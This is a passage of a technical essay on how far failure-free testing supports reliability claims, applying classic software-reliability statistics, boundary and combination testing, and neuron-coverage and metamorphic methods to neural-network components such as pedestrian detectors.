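In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most of the individual neurons in modern networks. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent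 remain unexplained. The Qwen3-32B estimates count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activity.

If he is right, Worden's picture of a network as an unstructured catalogue of weights is wrong. But knowing what each neuron responds to does not yet let us predict what the network will do with an untried input. The valve's makers knew every part in it and still needed a test to learn that cold and age reinforce each other. To replace testing, a theory would have to cover such combinations at least well enough to identify the conditions in which the network is likely to fail, and Cammarata's percentages do not measure whether a theory can do this.

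A passed test is evidence about untested conditions only if something connects them with the tested ones. This connection need not be a complete theory. A regularity with a known range is enough, as is random sampling from the conditions of use for claims about how often a system fails. Argument alone can establish these points, but not whether a particular network has such regularities or how far they extend. Worden claims that there are none to be found, and testing that claim requires measuring how networks behave.

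## How much reliability a run of tests without failure supports

Suppose the testers of the small program that opens the relief valve have never seen its code. They repeatedly pick conditions at random from the operational profile and raise the pressure to 10 bar, and the valve opens every time. Without knowing how the program works, they can still put an upper limit on how often it will fail, and that limit depends on how many tests they have run.

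### Three divided by the failure rate

Let *p* be the probability that the program fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a clean run is 90 percent over 100 trials, 37 percent over 1,000 and 5 percent over 2,995. A program that fails once in a thousand trials or more often would therefore get through 2,995 trials at most one time in twenty. When a program does get through, engineers say they have 95 percent confidence that it fails less often than that. In general,

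$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both versions for the reliability levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. A claim that is ten times stronger always takes ten times as many trials, so a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion.

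The 95 percent describes the test, not this particular program. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret it as a 19-in-20 chance that the program meets the requirement, as most people would like to, but that interpretation also requires some estimate of how common good and bad programs were before the test.

If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need more trials:

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx\frac{4.74}{p}$$

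If one failure is allowed, showing with 95 percent confidence that a program's failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 4,740 trials. If two are allowed, it takes about 6,300. Testers must decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan on 3/*p* trials, see a failure and then extend the run to 4.74/*p*, they have given the program two chances to pass, and a program that fails at exactly the rate *p* would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

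Developers will usually want to repair the fault, and the trials run before the repair may then no longer count as evidence of the program's reliability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. He writes that the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the trials since the repair.

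### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Taking each mile as a trial, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode (its successor, Waymo, has since counted more than 270 million without a driver). Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test for them takes less driving. It requires 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

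A good car could also easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in an average of three deaths over 275 million miles, and would have only a 5 percent chance of passing with none. A car twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74 percent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet that does have fatal crashes would need to drive in testing. Estimating its death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. If the cars are 20 percent safer than people, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting this takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. If they are only 5 percent safer, the test takes 215 billion miles.

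The public may want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement was "nowhere near good enough". They think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Supporting a claim of 100 times better would take 27.5 billion miles of driving without failure.

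Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not establish that self-driving cars are safe. This is right for deaths but much less so for crashes, which a fleet can count within months or years. Inferring the death rate from the crash rate requires assuming that self-driving cars' crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes, and the cars may crash in different ways.

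### A billion hours

Aircraft makers face a harder target than car makers. A failure that prevents safe flight and landing must be so rare that nobody expects one during the service life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure per billion flight hours. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, asked what it would take to show that software meets such a target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

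One might object that software has no failure rate, since a program given the same input in the same state always gives the same answer. Butler and Finelli agree that it is simply correct or incorrect. But the world outside decides which inputs arrive and when, so failures still come at random times. If the program receives *K* inputs per hour and each causes a failure with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

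$$P(t)=1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Ktp}$$

Butler and Finelli used the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing a single copy until it fails would take 1,141,550 years on average. With 100 copies, the average wait for the first failure is 11,415 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. To claim the same failure rate with 95 percent confidence from a run without failures, testers would need three times as long, by the 3/*p* rule. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

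They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years, provided somebody can check the answers at that speed. The exception doesn't help with flight controls, which get at least ten inputs a second.

### Repairs and spare copies

Developers usually remove faults as they find them, rather than just watching a program run for years, so its failure rate falls. Reliability growth models plot this decline and extrapolate it.

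Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted fairly well, with each repair dividing the probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement is 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But the developers have to find the 23rd fault before they can remove it, and by then it would cause a failure about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

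So even if the line continues all the way down, which nobody could check, it saves little testing. Faults that appear frequently tend to be removed early, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In Littlewood's example of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much running time had increased the estimate less than fourfold. He also cites Adams's data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

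Another way to arrive at a very low failure probability is to multiply several higher ones. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Presumably, if one neural network fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, a second network is also more likely to fail.

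Testers also cannot show that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably still show no coincident failures.

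### Even odds

The same clean run can answer a more practical question, which is how likely the system is to keep going. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose that before the test every value of λ seems equally likely. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible and the probability density for λ is *t*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is then the average of e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> over that density:

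$$\int_0^\infty t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has even odds of running for another. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published this result in 1993. To be 95 percent sure that a system will run for the next year without failing, one needs it to have already run for 19 years without failing.

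Treating every failure rate as equally likely is itself an assumption, and a pessimistic one for a product that competent people built, because it gives a lot of weight to very high failure rates. Another common way of expressing ignorance, the Jeffreys prior, favours low rates more and gives 71 percent instead of 50. That difference is substantial, but still too small to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that this claim would need about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

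### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft nevertheless have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is because aircraft makers, besides testing, examine the design and construction until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain. The test results then add to this existing confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state a full prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly do that. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method in which the assessor states only the few probabilities for which there is strong evidence. Of the many priors consistent with those probabilities, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic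 estimate of reliability.

A simple case shows how it works. An assessor believes with probability θ that the system has no faults at all, and has no opinion about how often it fails if it does have some. After *t*<sub>0</sub> clean hours, the worst-case chance of surviving another *t* is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \frac{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda(t_0+t)}}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda t_0}}$$

Here are some values, with the even-odds formula for comparison:

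| Further time without failure | No prior information | 50% sure of no faults | 95% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the test | 91% | 97% | 99.8% |
| As long as the test | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| Ten times the test | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the gain as roughly tenfold. With 95 percent confidence in the design, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The bottom row is consistent with this. But an assessor who is 95 percent sure that the system has no faults is already, before any test, at least 95 percent sure that it will get through any future period, however long. For a period ten times as long as the test, the test adds 1.4 percentage points. The gain is limited by the possibility that the system fails about once in four test lengths, because such a system would probably pass the test and then fail during the longer period. Testing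 helps more for shorter periods. It cuts the assessor's doubt from 5 percent to 1.3 percent for a period as long as the test, and to 0.2 percent for one a tenth as long.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the basis for the 95 percent figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars and finds that it has substantial advantages only if the design gives strong grounds for expecting safety before road testing begins. Such grounds are hard to quantify. Littlewood notes that surprisingly little data exists on how reliable software is after a given development process, and that any such figure would be an average over projects.

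He describes how this worked at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main protection software had 100,000 lines of code. The designers wanted to claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessors had evidence from the development process, from an automated analysis that could not handle some of the more complex code, and from many tests that did not represent real demands. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one in 1,000, and engineers found that was sufficient when they re-examined the safety of the whole plant. A later statistical test ran about 46,000 demands, the number needed to support the original claim with 99 percent confidence.

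### Extending the claim year by year

Even with a tenfold gain, supporting a claim of a billion hours without failure would take 100 million hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby instead build up to that claim in stages. In its first year a new system has few copies in service, which might run for 100,000 hours in all. With prior confidence in the design, 10,000 hours of testing will support a claim of 100,000 hours without failure, and ten copies can complete that testing in six weeks. If the year passes without a failure, the 100,000 hours of service become evidence for the next million, and so on as the fleet grows.

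Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this procedure when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. That confidence matters because, as the table above shows, someone with only a clean record would give each tenfold extension a one in eleven chance of passing without failure.

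Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but think it ethically sound, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the first year and later experience only lowers it. They compare this with the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. If nobody changes the system, its actual failure rate is the same in the first year as in the fifth. But early users rely on a design that engineers know less about, and if the prior confidence was misplaced, they will be the first to experience the resulting failures.

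The procedure assumes no failures. When one occurs in commercial aviation, investigators examine it and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Littlewood's advice to restart the count after a repair is consistent with this, because a repaired system is probably better than it was but nobody has yet tested it for long.

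### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations all assume that the tests come from the operational profile, that trials are independent, that the oracle catches every failure, that the system stays the same and that the future resembles the past. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because developers tend to "put in the numbers" without checking these assumptions.

They insist that the inputs in the new use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The operating record won't contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, although only one input has changed. In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that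 a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Some claims do not require the inputs in testing and in use to be identical. If a fraction ε of the inputs changes, the failure rate can rise by at most ε. A new kind of input that appears once in a thousand inputs could therefore raise the failure rate by up to 0.1 percentage points. That could invalidate a claim of one failure in a million, but it would hardly matter for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, which has a 7 percent allowance for misses.

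With a learned component, it is difficult even to write the operational profile down. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure a classifier by its probability of misclassifying a random input, where "random" means drawn from the profile:

$$\lambda=\int_{\mathcal X} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier misclassifies *x* and 0 otherwise, and Op(*x*) is the probability density of meeting *x* in use. For the valve, Op is a distribution over temperature and age. For the camera of the underwater robot they simulated, it is a distribution over images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers each. They used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, then estimated the distribution of those numbers. This estimate can reflect only the images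 that somebody had collected.

The number of failure-free tests needed, 3/*p*, does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A run of 3,000 random images without failure supports the same claim whether the camera could produce a million different images or 10<sup>100,000</sup>. For this simple count, Dong and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that standard statistical methods would need very large samples because there are so many possible images. The difficulty is in drawing the images at random from the conditions of use.

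If the labels used to test an image classifier hide half of its errors, testers need twice as many trials to support the same claim. Worse, a network that learned from the same labellers may repeat their mistakes, and the test will then count those answers as right. Dong and colleagues offer a partial remedy, based on an observation that pictures of different things in several standard image collections always differ by more than a certain distance. Every variation within a smaller distance of a labelled picture should therefore have the same label, so a program can test thousands of variations without asking anyone to label them. For ordinarily trained classifiers on two standard collections, they found that the average error across such neighbourhoods was higher than the error on the test images themselves. These tests do not show whether a camera would produce those variations in use.

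Learned components also make it harder to assume that the system stays the same throughout testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that developers keep updating self-driving cars while they collect the test miles. After a small repair to an ordinary program, an engineer can sometimes argue that the rest of the code is untouched. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so it is harder to justify counting any of the failure-free tests run before the change.

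These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is easy to overlook. To show with 95 percent confidence that SMIRK meets its limit of one false alarm per thousand images would take about 3,000 images without a false alarm, and its 7 percent limit on misses would take only 42 pedestrians detected in a row. A simulator can produce that many images quickly, but the final test set contained only three human figures. If the detector fails on a type of clothing or build, all the images of one figure will tend to succeed or fail together, so the test has only three trials for that kind of failure. Three successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 63 percent of figures cause such failures, and only if the three had been picked at random.

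An assessor can allow for such dependence, but the tests may then support less confidence. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conservative results a good deal. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence can even become less confident as the run without failures gets longer, because the assessor takes the run as a sign that the system is not quite good enough.

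For a learned component, though, the greatest difficulty is obtaining the prior confidence that the table's right-hand columns require. Nobody can be 95 percent sure that a detector has no faults when its acceptance criterion allows misses. One could try to be 95 percent sure of a weaker claim, such as a miss rate below one in 10,000. But Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand machine learning well enough for this, and Dong and colleagues find that the prior knowledge these methods require is hard to gather.

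Bloomfield and Rushby would rather rely on simpler components that guard the learned one. In a calculation by Littlewood that suits this arrangement, a complex main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and a simple backup has a 1 percent chance of containing any fault. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the pair fails at most about once in a million demands, even if a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. This independence is more believable than the kind Knight and Leveson refuted. Sizewell B had such a backup, hard-wired and much simpler than the software. A detector's backup, like Worden's outer system, would have to recognize pedestrians itself, so it is unlikely to be that simple.

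### What the count can show from outside

After *n* trials without failure, the limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate holds for a neural network as much as for a valve, because calculating it requires no knowledge of how the component works inside. In practice, testers can bring the limit down to one in 1,000 fairly easily and to one in 10,000 with effort, as at Sizewell. Bloomfield and Rushby associate one in 1,000 with weak assurance and reserve "strong" for one in a billion. Going below 3/*n* without more trials requires an assumption about how rare failures relate to common ones, such as researchers make in extreme-value forecasts for language models.

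The figure is also an average over everything in the profile. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred is a child. A detector that finds 3,000 pedestrians in a row has a miss rate below one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. About 30 of those pedestrians were children, so the same test shows only that the detector misses fewer than one child in ten. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for children would take about 300,000 randomly sampled pedestrians, or 3,000 children if testers select them deliberately. Testers who do this can still calculate an overall rate if they know how often children appear on the road.

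## Experiments on how to choose ordinary and extreme test cases

Random tests drawn from the operational profile can show how often a program fails, but they are slow to find a particular fault. If a fault causes one failure in 10,000 runs, a thousand random tests will miss it nine times out of ten. Testers looking for faults to repair therefore choose inputs deliberately. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared methods of choosing inputs, mostly by counting how many known faults each method finds in the same programs.

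### One test per class, or tests at random

For the program that opens the valve at 10 bar, a tester who runs one test per equivalence class might choose readings of 5 and 13 bar. A tester who uses random testing instead has a computer draw two readings at random from the whole range of 0 to 16 bar.

Testing by class works only if the members of a class behave alike. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all of its members or fails on all of them. If the valve program fails above 14 bar, the class "10 bar or above" is not homogeneous, and a test at 13 bar passes without revealing the fault. It is easy to split the class at 14 bar once the fault is known, which Hamlet and Taylor compare to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

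In 1984, Duran and Ntafos worked out how much imperfect classes help. Let θ<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of inputs in class *i* on which the program fails, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> the share of all inputs that fall in that class, and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> the number of tests in it, with *n* tests in total. The chances of seeing at least one failure are

$$P_{\text{classes}}=1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}\qquad P_{\text{random}}=1-\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\theta_i\Big)^{n}$$

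They simulated programs with 25 or 50 classes of input and ran one test in each class. Every class had a 2 percent chance of failing on more than 98 percent of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9 percent. Most classes were therefore nearly homogeneous, which should favour testing by class. But according to Hamlet and Taylor, 32 random tests would have been as effective on average as 25 tests chosen by class.

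Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the result depended on the settings, so they varied them. In one set of their simulations with the original settings, tests by class had a 68 percent chance of finding a failure and random tests had a 58 percent chance. When they changed the number of classes, the tests per class and the share of failing classes, random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as testing by class. Making the classes more homogeneous helped only a little. A large advantage for testing by class required about as many classes as the inverse of the failure rate. For example, if a program fails on every input in one of 100 equally common classes, one test per class is certain to find the failure, while 100 random tests have a 63 percent chance of finding it.

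Testing by class did better than random testing when the classes most likely to fail were also rare in use. Random tests seldom reach such classes. In one simulation, testing by class had a 71 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 48 percent for random testing. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend "suspicion testing", or running more tests on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late, or that make somebody on the project uneasy.

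Dividing inputs into classes can also make testing less effective than choosing tests at random. If 99 percent of inputs belong to a class in which 1 percent of inputs fail, and the rest belong to a class in which none fail, one test in each class has a 1 percent chance of finding a failure, while two random tests have a nearly 2 percent chance. This can't happen if testers give each class tests in proportion to its share of use, because the weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates never exceeds their weighted arithmetic mean. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, argues that some earlier conclusions that testing by class is inefficient were incorrect.

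If 32 random tests are as good as 25 chosen ones, choosing tests is worthwhile only if it adds less than 28 percent to the effort each one takes. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* makes a similar point about an ideal method that tests every error-revealing class exactly once. The more analysis each test requires, the less efficient even that method becomes compared with random testing.

### Why boundary tests find so many faults

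Those failure rates were all assumed. Real faults often have a structure that testers can exploit, because programs decide by comparing values and programmers sometimes get the comparison slightly wrong. Suppose the valve program opens the valve at 10.2 bar instead of 10. It is wrong only for readings from 10 up to 10.2, an eightieth of the range. The tests at 5 and 13 bar pass, and about 55 random readings are needed for an even chance of exposing the fault, but a single reading of exactly 10 bar exposes it. If the programmer wrote "more than 10" instead of "10 or more", 10 is the only reading that fails.

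A boundary tester knows from the requirement at what value the behaviour should change, and tests near that value because a misplaced comparison causes errors right next to it.

Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, measured the advantage on real faults from an avionics system of about 20,000 lines. For each fault, he worked out every input that triggered it and every set of inputs that would satisfy each test method. From these he calculated the probability that each method would find the fault, so the results didn't depend on which values a particular tester picked.

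| Method | Mean chance of finding a fault | Tests per module |
|---|---|---|
| One test per class | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Boundary values | 0.79 | 13.6 |
| Random, enough to match classes | 0.33 | 8 |
| Random, enough to match boundaries | 0.79 | about 50,000 |

The first and third rows agree well with the simulations. Reid found the success of random testing so hard to believe that he spent considerable time rechecking the calculations.

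He later discarded three faults after finding that wrong values in the original test equipment had hidden them from tests that should have caught them. Without those faults, and with each method using as few tests as possible, boundary testing scored 0.75 and testing by class only 0.16. If removing three faults can halve a score, the study probably contained no more than about twenty, all from one system. But the small sample is hardly enough to explain such a large gap between the methods.

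The second comparison also covered methods that use the code to choose tests that exercise its branches and conditions. The best of these scored 0.17, and six random tests per module outperformed all of them, including the method that the aviation industry requires for its most critical software. However, these methods were at a disadvantage because the developers had already tested every branch and had presumably removed many of the faults that such tests find.

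### What testers notice

Reid's probabilities assume that whoever runs a test recognizes a wrong answer. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), 32 professional programmers and 42 students each tested three of four programs. The four programs contained 34 faults, some made by the original programmers and some planted. Each person read the code of one program without running it, tested another with inputs chosen from classes and their boundaries, and wrote tests that execute every statement of the third.

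The professionals found the most faults by reading, 1.24 more per program than their average with the other two methods. They found 1.11 more with classes and boundaries than with statement tests. One group of students did equally well with reading and with classes and boundaries, and another did about equally well with all three. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment, run eight times with students, in which reading came last and the other two methods tied. Recommending one method for everybody seems unwise on this evidence.

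A more useful result from Basili and Selby is that testers noticed only 70.3 percent of the faults visible in their own output. The inputs had exposed the other faults, but the testers, who served as the oracle, missed them when comparing the output with the specification. The tests executed 97 percent of the statements on average, and testers whose tests executed more statements did not find more faults.

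### Every pair of conditions

The relief valve failed only when it was both old and cold. Testers can look for such interactions without trying every combination. Suppose the valve has three parameters with two values each, which gives eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Temperature | Age | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | new | steam |
| 2 | cold | old | water |
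| 3 | hot | new | water |
| 4 | hot | old | steam |

Test 2 catches the valve that fails when cold and old. A valve that failed only when cold, old and filled with steam would pass all four tests, because none of them combines those three conditions. Testing every pair of values takes fewer tests than testing every combination, and the difference grows with the number of parameters. For ten parameters with two values each, six tests can cover every pair, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

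Whether testing pairs of parameters is enough depends on how many parameters it usually takes to trigger a failure. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the parameters involved in failures reported for a NASA database and compared the counts with those for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. One or two parameters were enough to trigger 97 percent of the failures in the medical devices, 93 percent in the database, 76 percent in the browser and 70 percent in the server. Three or fewer were enough to trigger at least 89 percent in each case, and no failure required more than six.

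This is good evidence for testing pairs and triples. But people report only the failures they run into, and a failure that needs seven unusual conditions at once may not have happened to anybody yet. The counts also assume that developers have listed the right parameters. SMIRK's 25 scenarios, for example, cover only pairs of the values its developers listed.

### What replaces a boundary in a neural network

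A pedestrian detector has a kind of boundary, where its confidence crosses the level at which it reports a pedestrian. A tester of the valve program knows to try 10 bar, but nobody can list the images in which a pedestrian is only just visible enough to count. No requirement specifies which images should lie at the detector's boundary, and the developers don't know which ones do.

Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network to cover, as statement tests cover code. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, survey these attempts, starting with the 2017 method DeepXplore and its measure, neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a chosen threshold. For a set of tests *T* and a network with neurons *N*,

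$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\big|\{\,n\in N:\ a_n(x)>t\ \text{for some }x\in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

where *a*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x* and *t* is the threshold. If a network has four neurons, and one image activates the first two while another activates the second and third, coverage is three quarters. A tester would then look for an image that activates the fourth.

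DeepGauge, from 2018, added a counterpart to boundary tests. It records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data and counts how many of these limits the tests exceed:

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{|\text{neurons driven above their highest}|+|\text{neurons driven below their lowest}|}{2\,|N|}$$

The analogy with code is weak. Tests have to execute a faulty statement to reveal its fault, so an unexecuted statement is a definite gap. A neuron contributes to many answers together with thousands of others, so activating it once tests very little. The limits in DeepGauge also differ from the valve's 10 bar, because they come from values observed in training and the output isn't required to change there.

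Marijan and Gotlieb report that testers can easily find a set of inputs that covers every neuron while the network remains vulnerable to trivial adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a test set better. They modified existing algorithms for generating adversarial images to also reward activating more neurons. As coverage rose, the test sets found fewer defects, the images looked less natural, and the network's answers became more skewed towards particular classes.

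All of this work used networks that are small by current standards. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a newer model have one main function, testers might at least be able to use a list of inactive neurons to identify features their inputs never contain. The list still wouldn't show which combinations of features are missing. Marijan and Gotlieb describe an attempt to apply combination testing to neurons, but it covered only pairs and had difficulty with large networks.

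### Tests without a right answer

After a tester chooses an image, somebody has to label it. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a label by checking a relation between two outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same answer for 37 and 143 degrees, because the two sines are equal. Similarly, a detector that finds a pedestrian on the left of an image should find one on the right when the tester mirrors the image.

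Developers can run millions of such tests, but a detector that misses the pedestrian in both images still passes. The expected relation between the outputs must also be correct for the change made to the input. Mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into "turn right", so a sign reader should give different answers for the two images. Marijan and Gotlieb add that writing relations for a large input space is laborious. They report that DeepTest, a method that altered the contrast, scale and blur of images, produced images too unrealistic for testing real-world systems.

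Another substitute for an oracle is to give the same input to several networks and investigate wherever they disagree, as DeepXplore does. This misses any mistake that all the networks make, and Knight and Leveson's separately written programs made the same mistakes more often than expected by chance.

### Tests aimed at suspected defects

Hamlet and Taylor's advice to test where one suspects trouble applies to neural networks better than coverage does. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, turn this advice into a procedure. Developers choose a measure of their test data and identify the kind of defect it addresses. They add data until the measure reaches its target, check whether the model performs worse on the added data, and then repeat the process with another measure.

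They tried this on a stop-sign recognizer that missed 3.33 percent of the signs in its original test set, which had no images labelled as snowy. When they added artificial snow, the recognizer missed 32.6 percent. A monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity lowered the miss rate among the remaining snowy images to 7.9 percent, though the vehicle would then need another way to handle the rejected ones.

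The second case was a network that marks railway track in images. Its test data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, which is 99.7 percent coverage. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog did not lower the score. With artificial fog on the test images, the average overlap between the marked and true areas fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent. The coverage measure would not have helped anyone think of fog, and was not needed to test its effect.

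Sahu and Carlan count an addition to the test set as good if performance falls, but this criterion is too easy to meet. Images that they altered to produce missing patterns of neuron activity made the recognizer miss 98.33 percent of stop signs, and random noise cut the overlap for railway track to about 5 percent. These are defects only if a camera could plausibly produce such images, which Sahu and Carlan agree developers have to check. The two cases show that the procedure can find weaknesses, but not that it finds more than collecting the same number of new images at random would, because Sahu and Carlan didn't compare the two methods.

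### Searching a simulator for hard cases

Testers can use a simulator to search for failures. For an emergency braking system, a search program might start with fifty random scenarios and score each by how close the car comes to the pedestrian. It keeps the scenarios with the closest approaches, changes them slightly (a faster walk, a later start, a lower sun), runs them again and repeats the process. The method doesn't need a specification to supply boundaries, but it needs a score that changes fairly gradually between similar scenarios. If one scenario in a million fails and the scenarios most like it score as safe, the scores can't guide the search towards the failure, and it does no better than random testing.

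In 2018, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched in this way for failures of a braking system that detects pedestrians. During the search, their method also fitted decision trees to the results to find the ranges of speed, position and other parameters where dangerous scenarios were concentrated, then searched more in those ranges. It found 78 percent more distinct critical scenarios than the same kind of search without the trees. Developers can also use the trees to see which simulator parameter ranges a group of failures has in common, and exclude those conditions from the operating domain.

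A search can still find only what the simulator can represent. In a study from about 2020, Borg and others ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detecting system in two commercial simulators. The search worked in both and exposed several of the same weaknesses, but the simulators differed noticeably in which scenarios violated the safety requirements and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. A failure in simulation is therefore a reason to try the scenario on a track before redesigning the system.

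### Finding faults and knowing what remains

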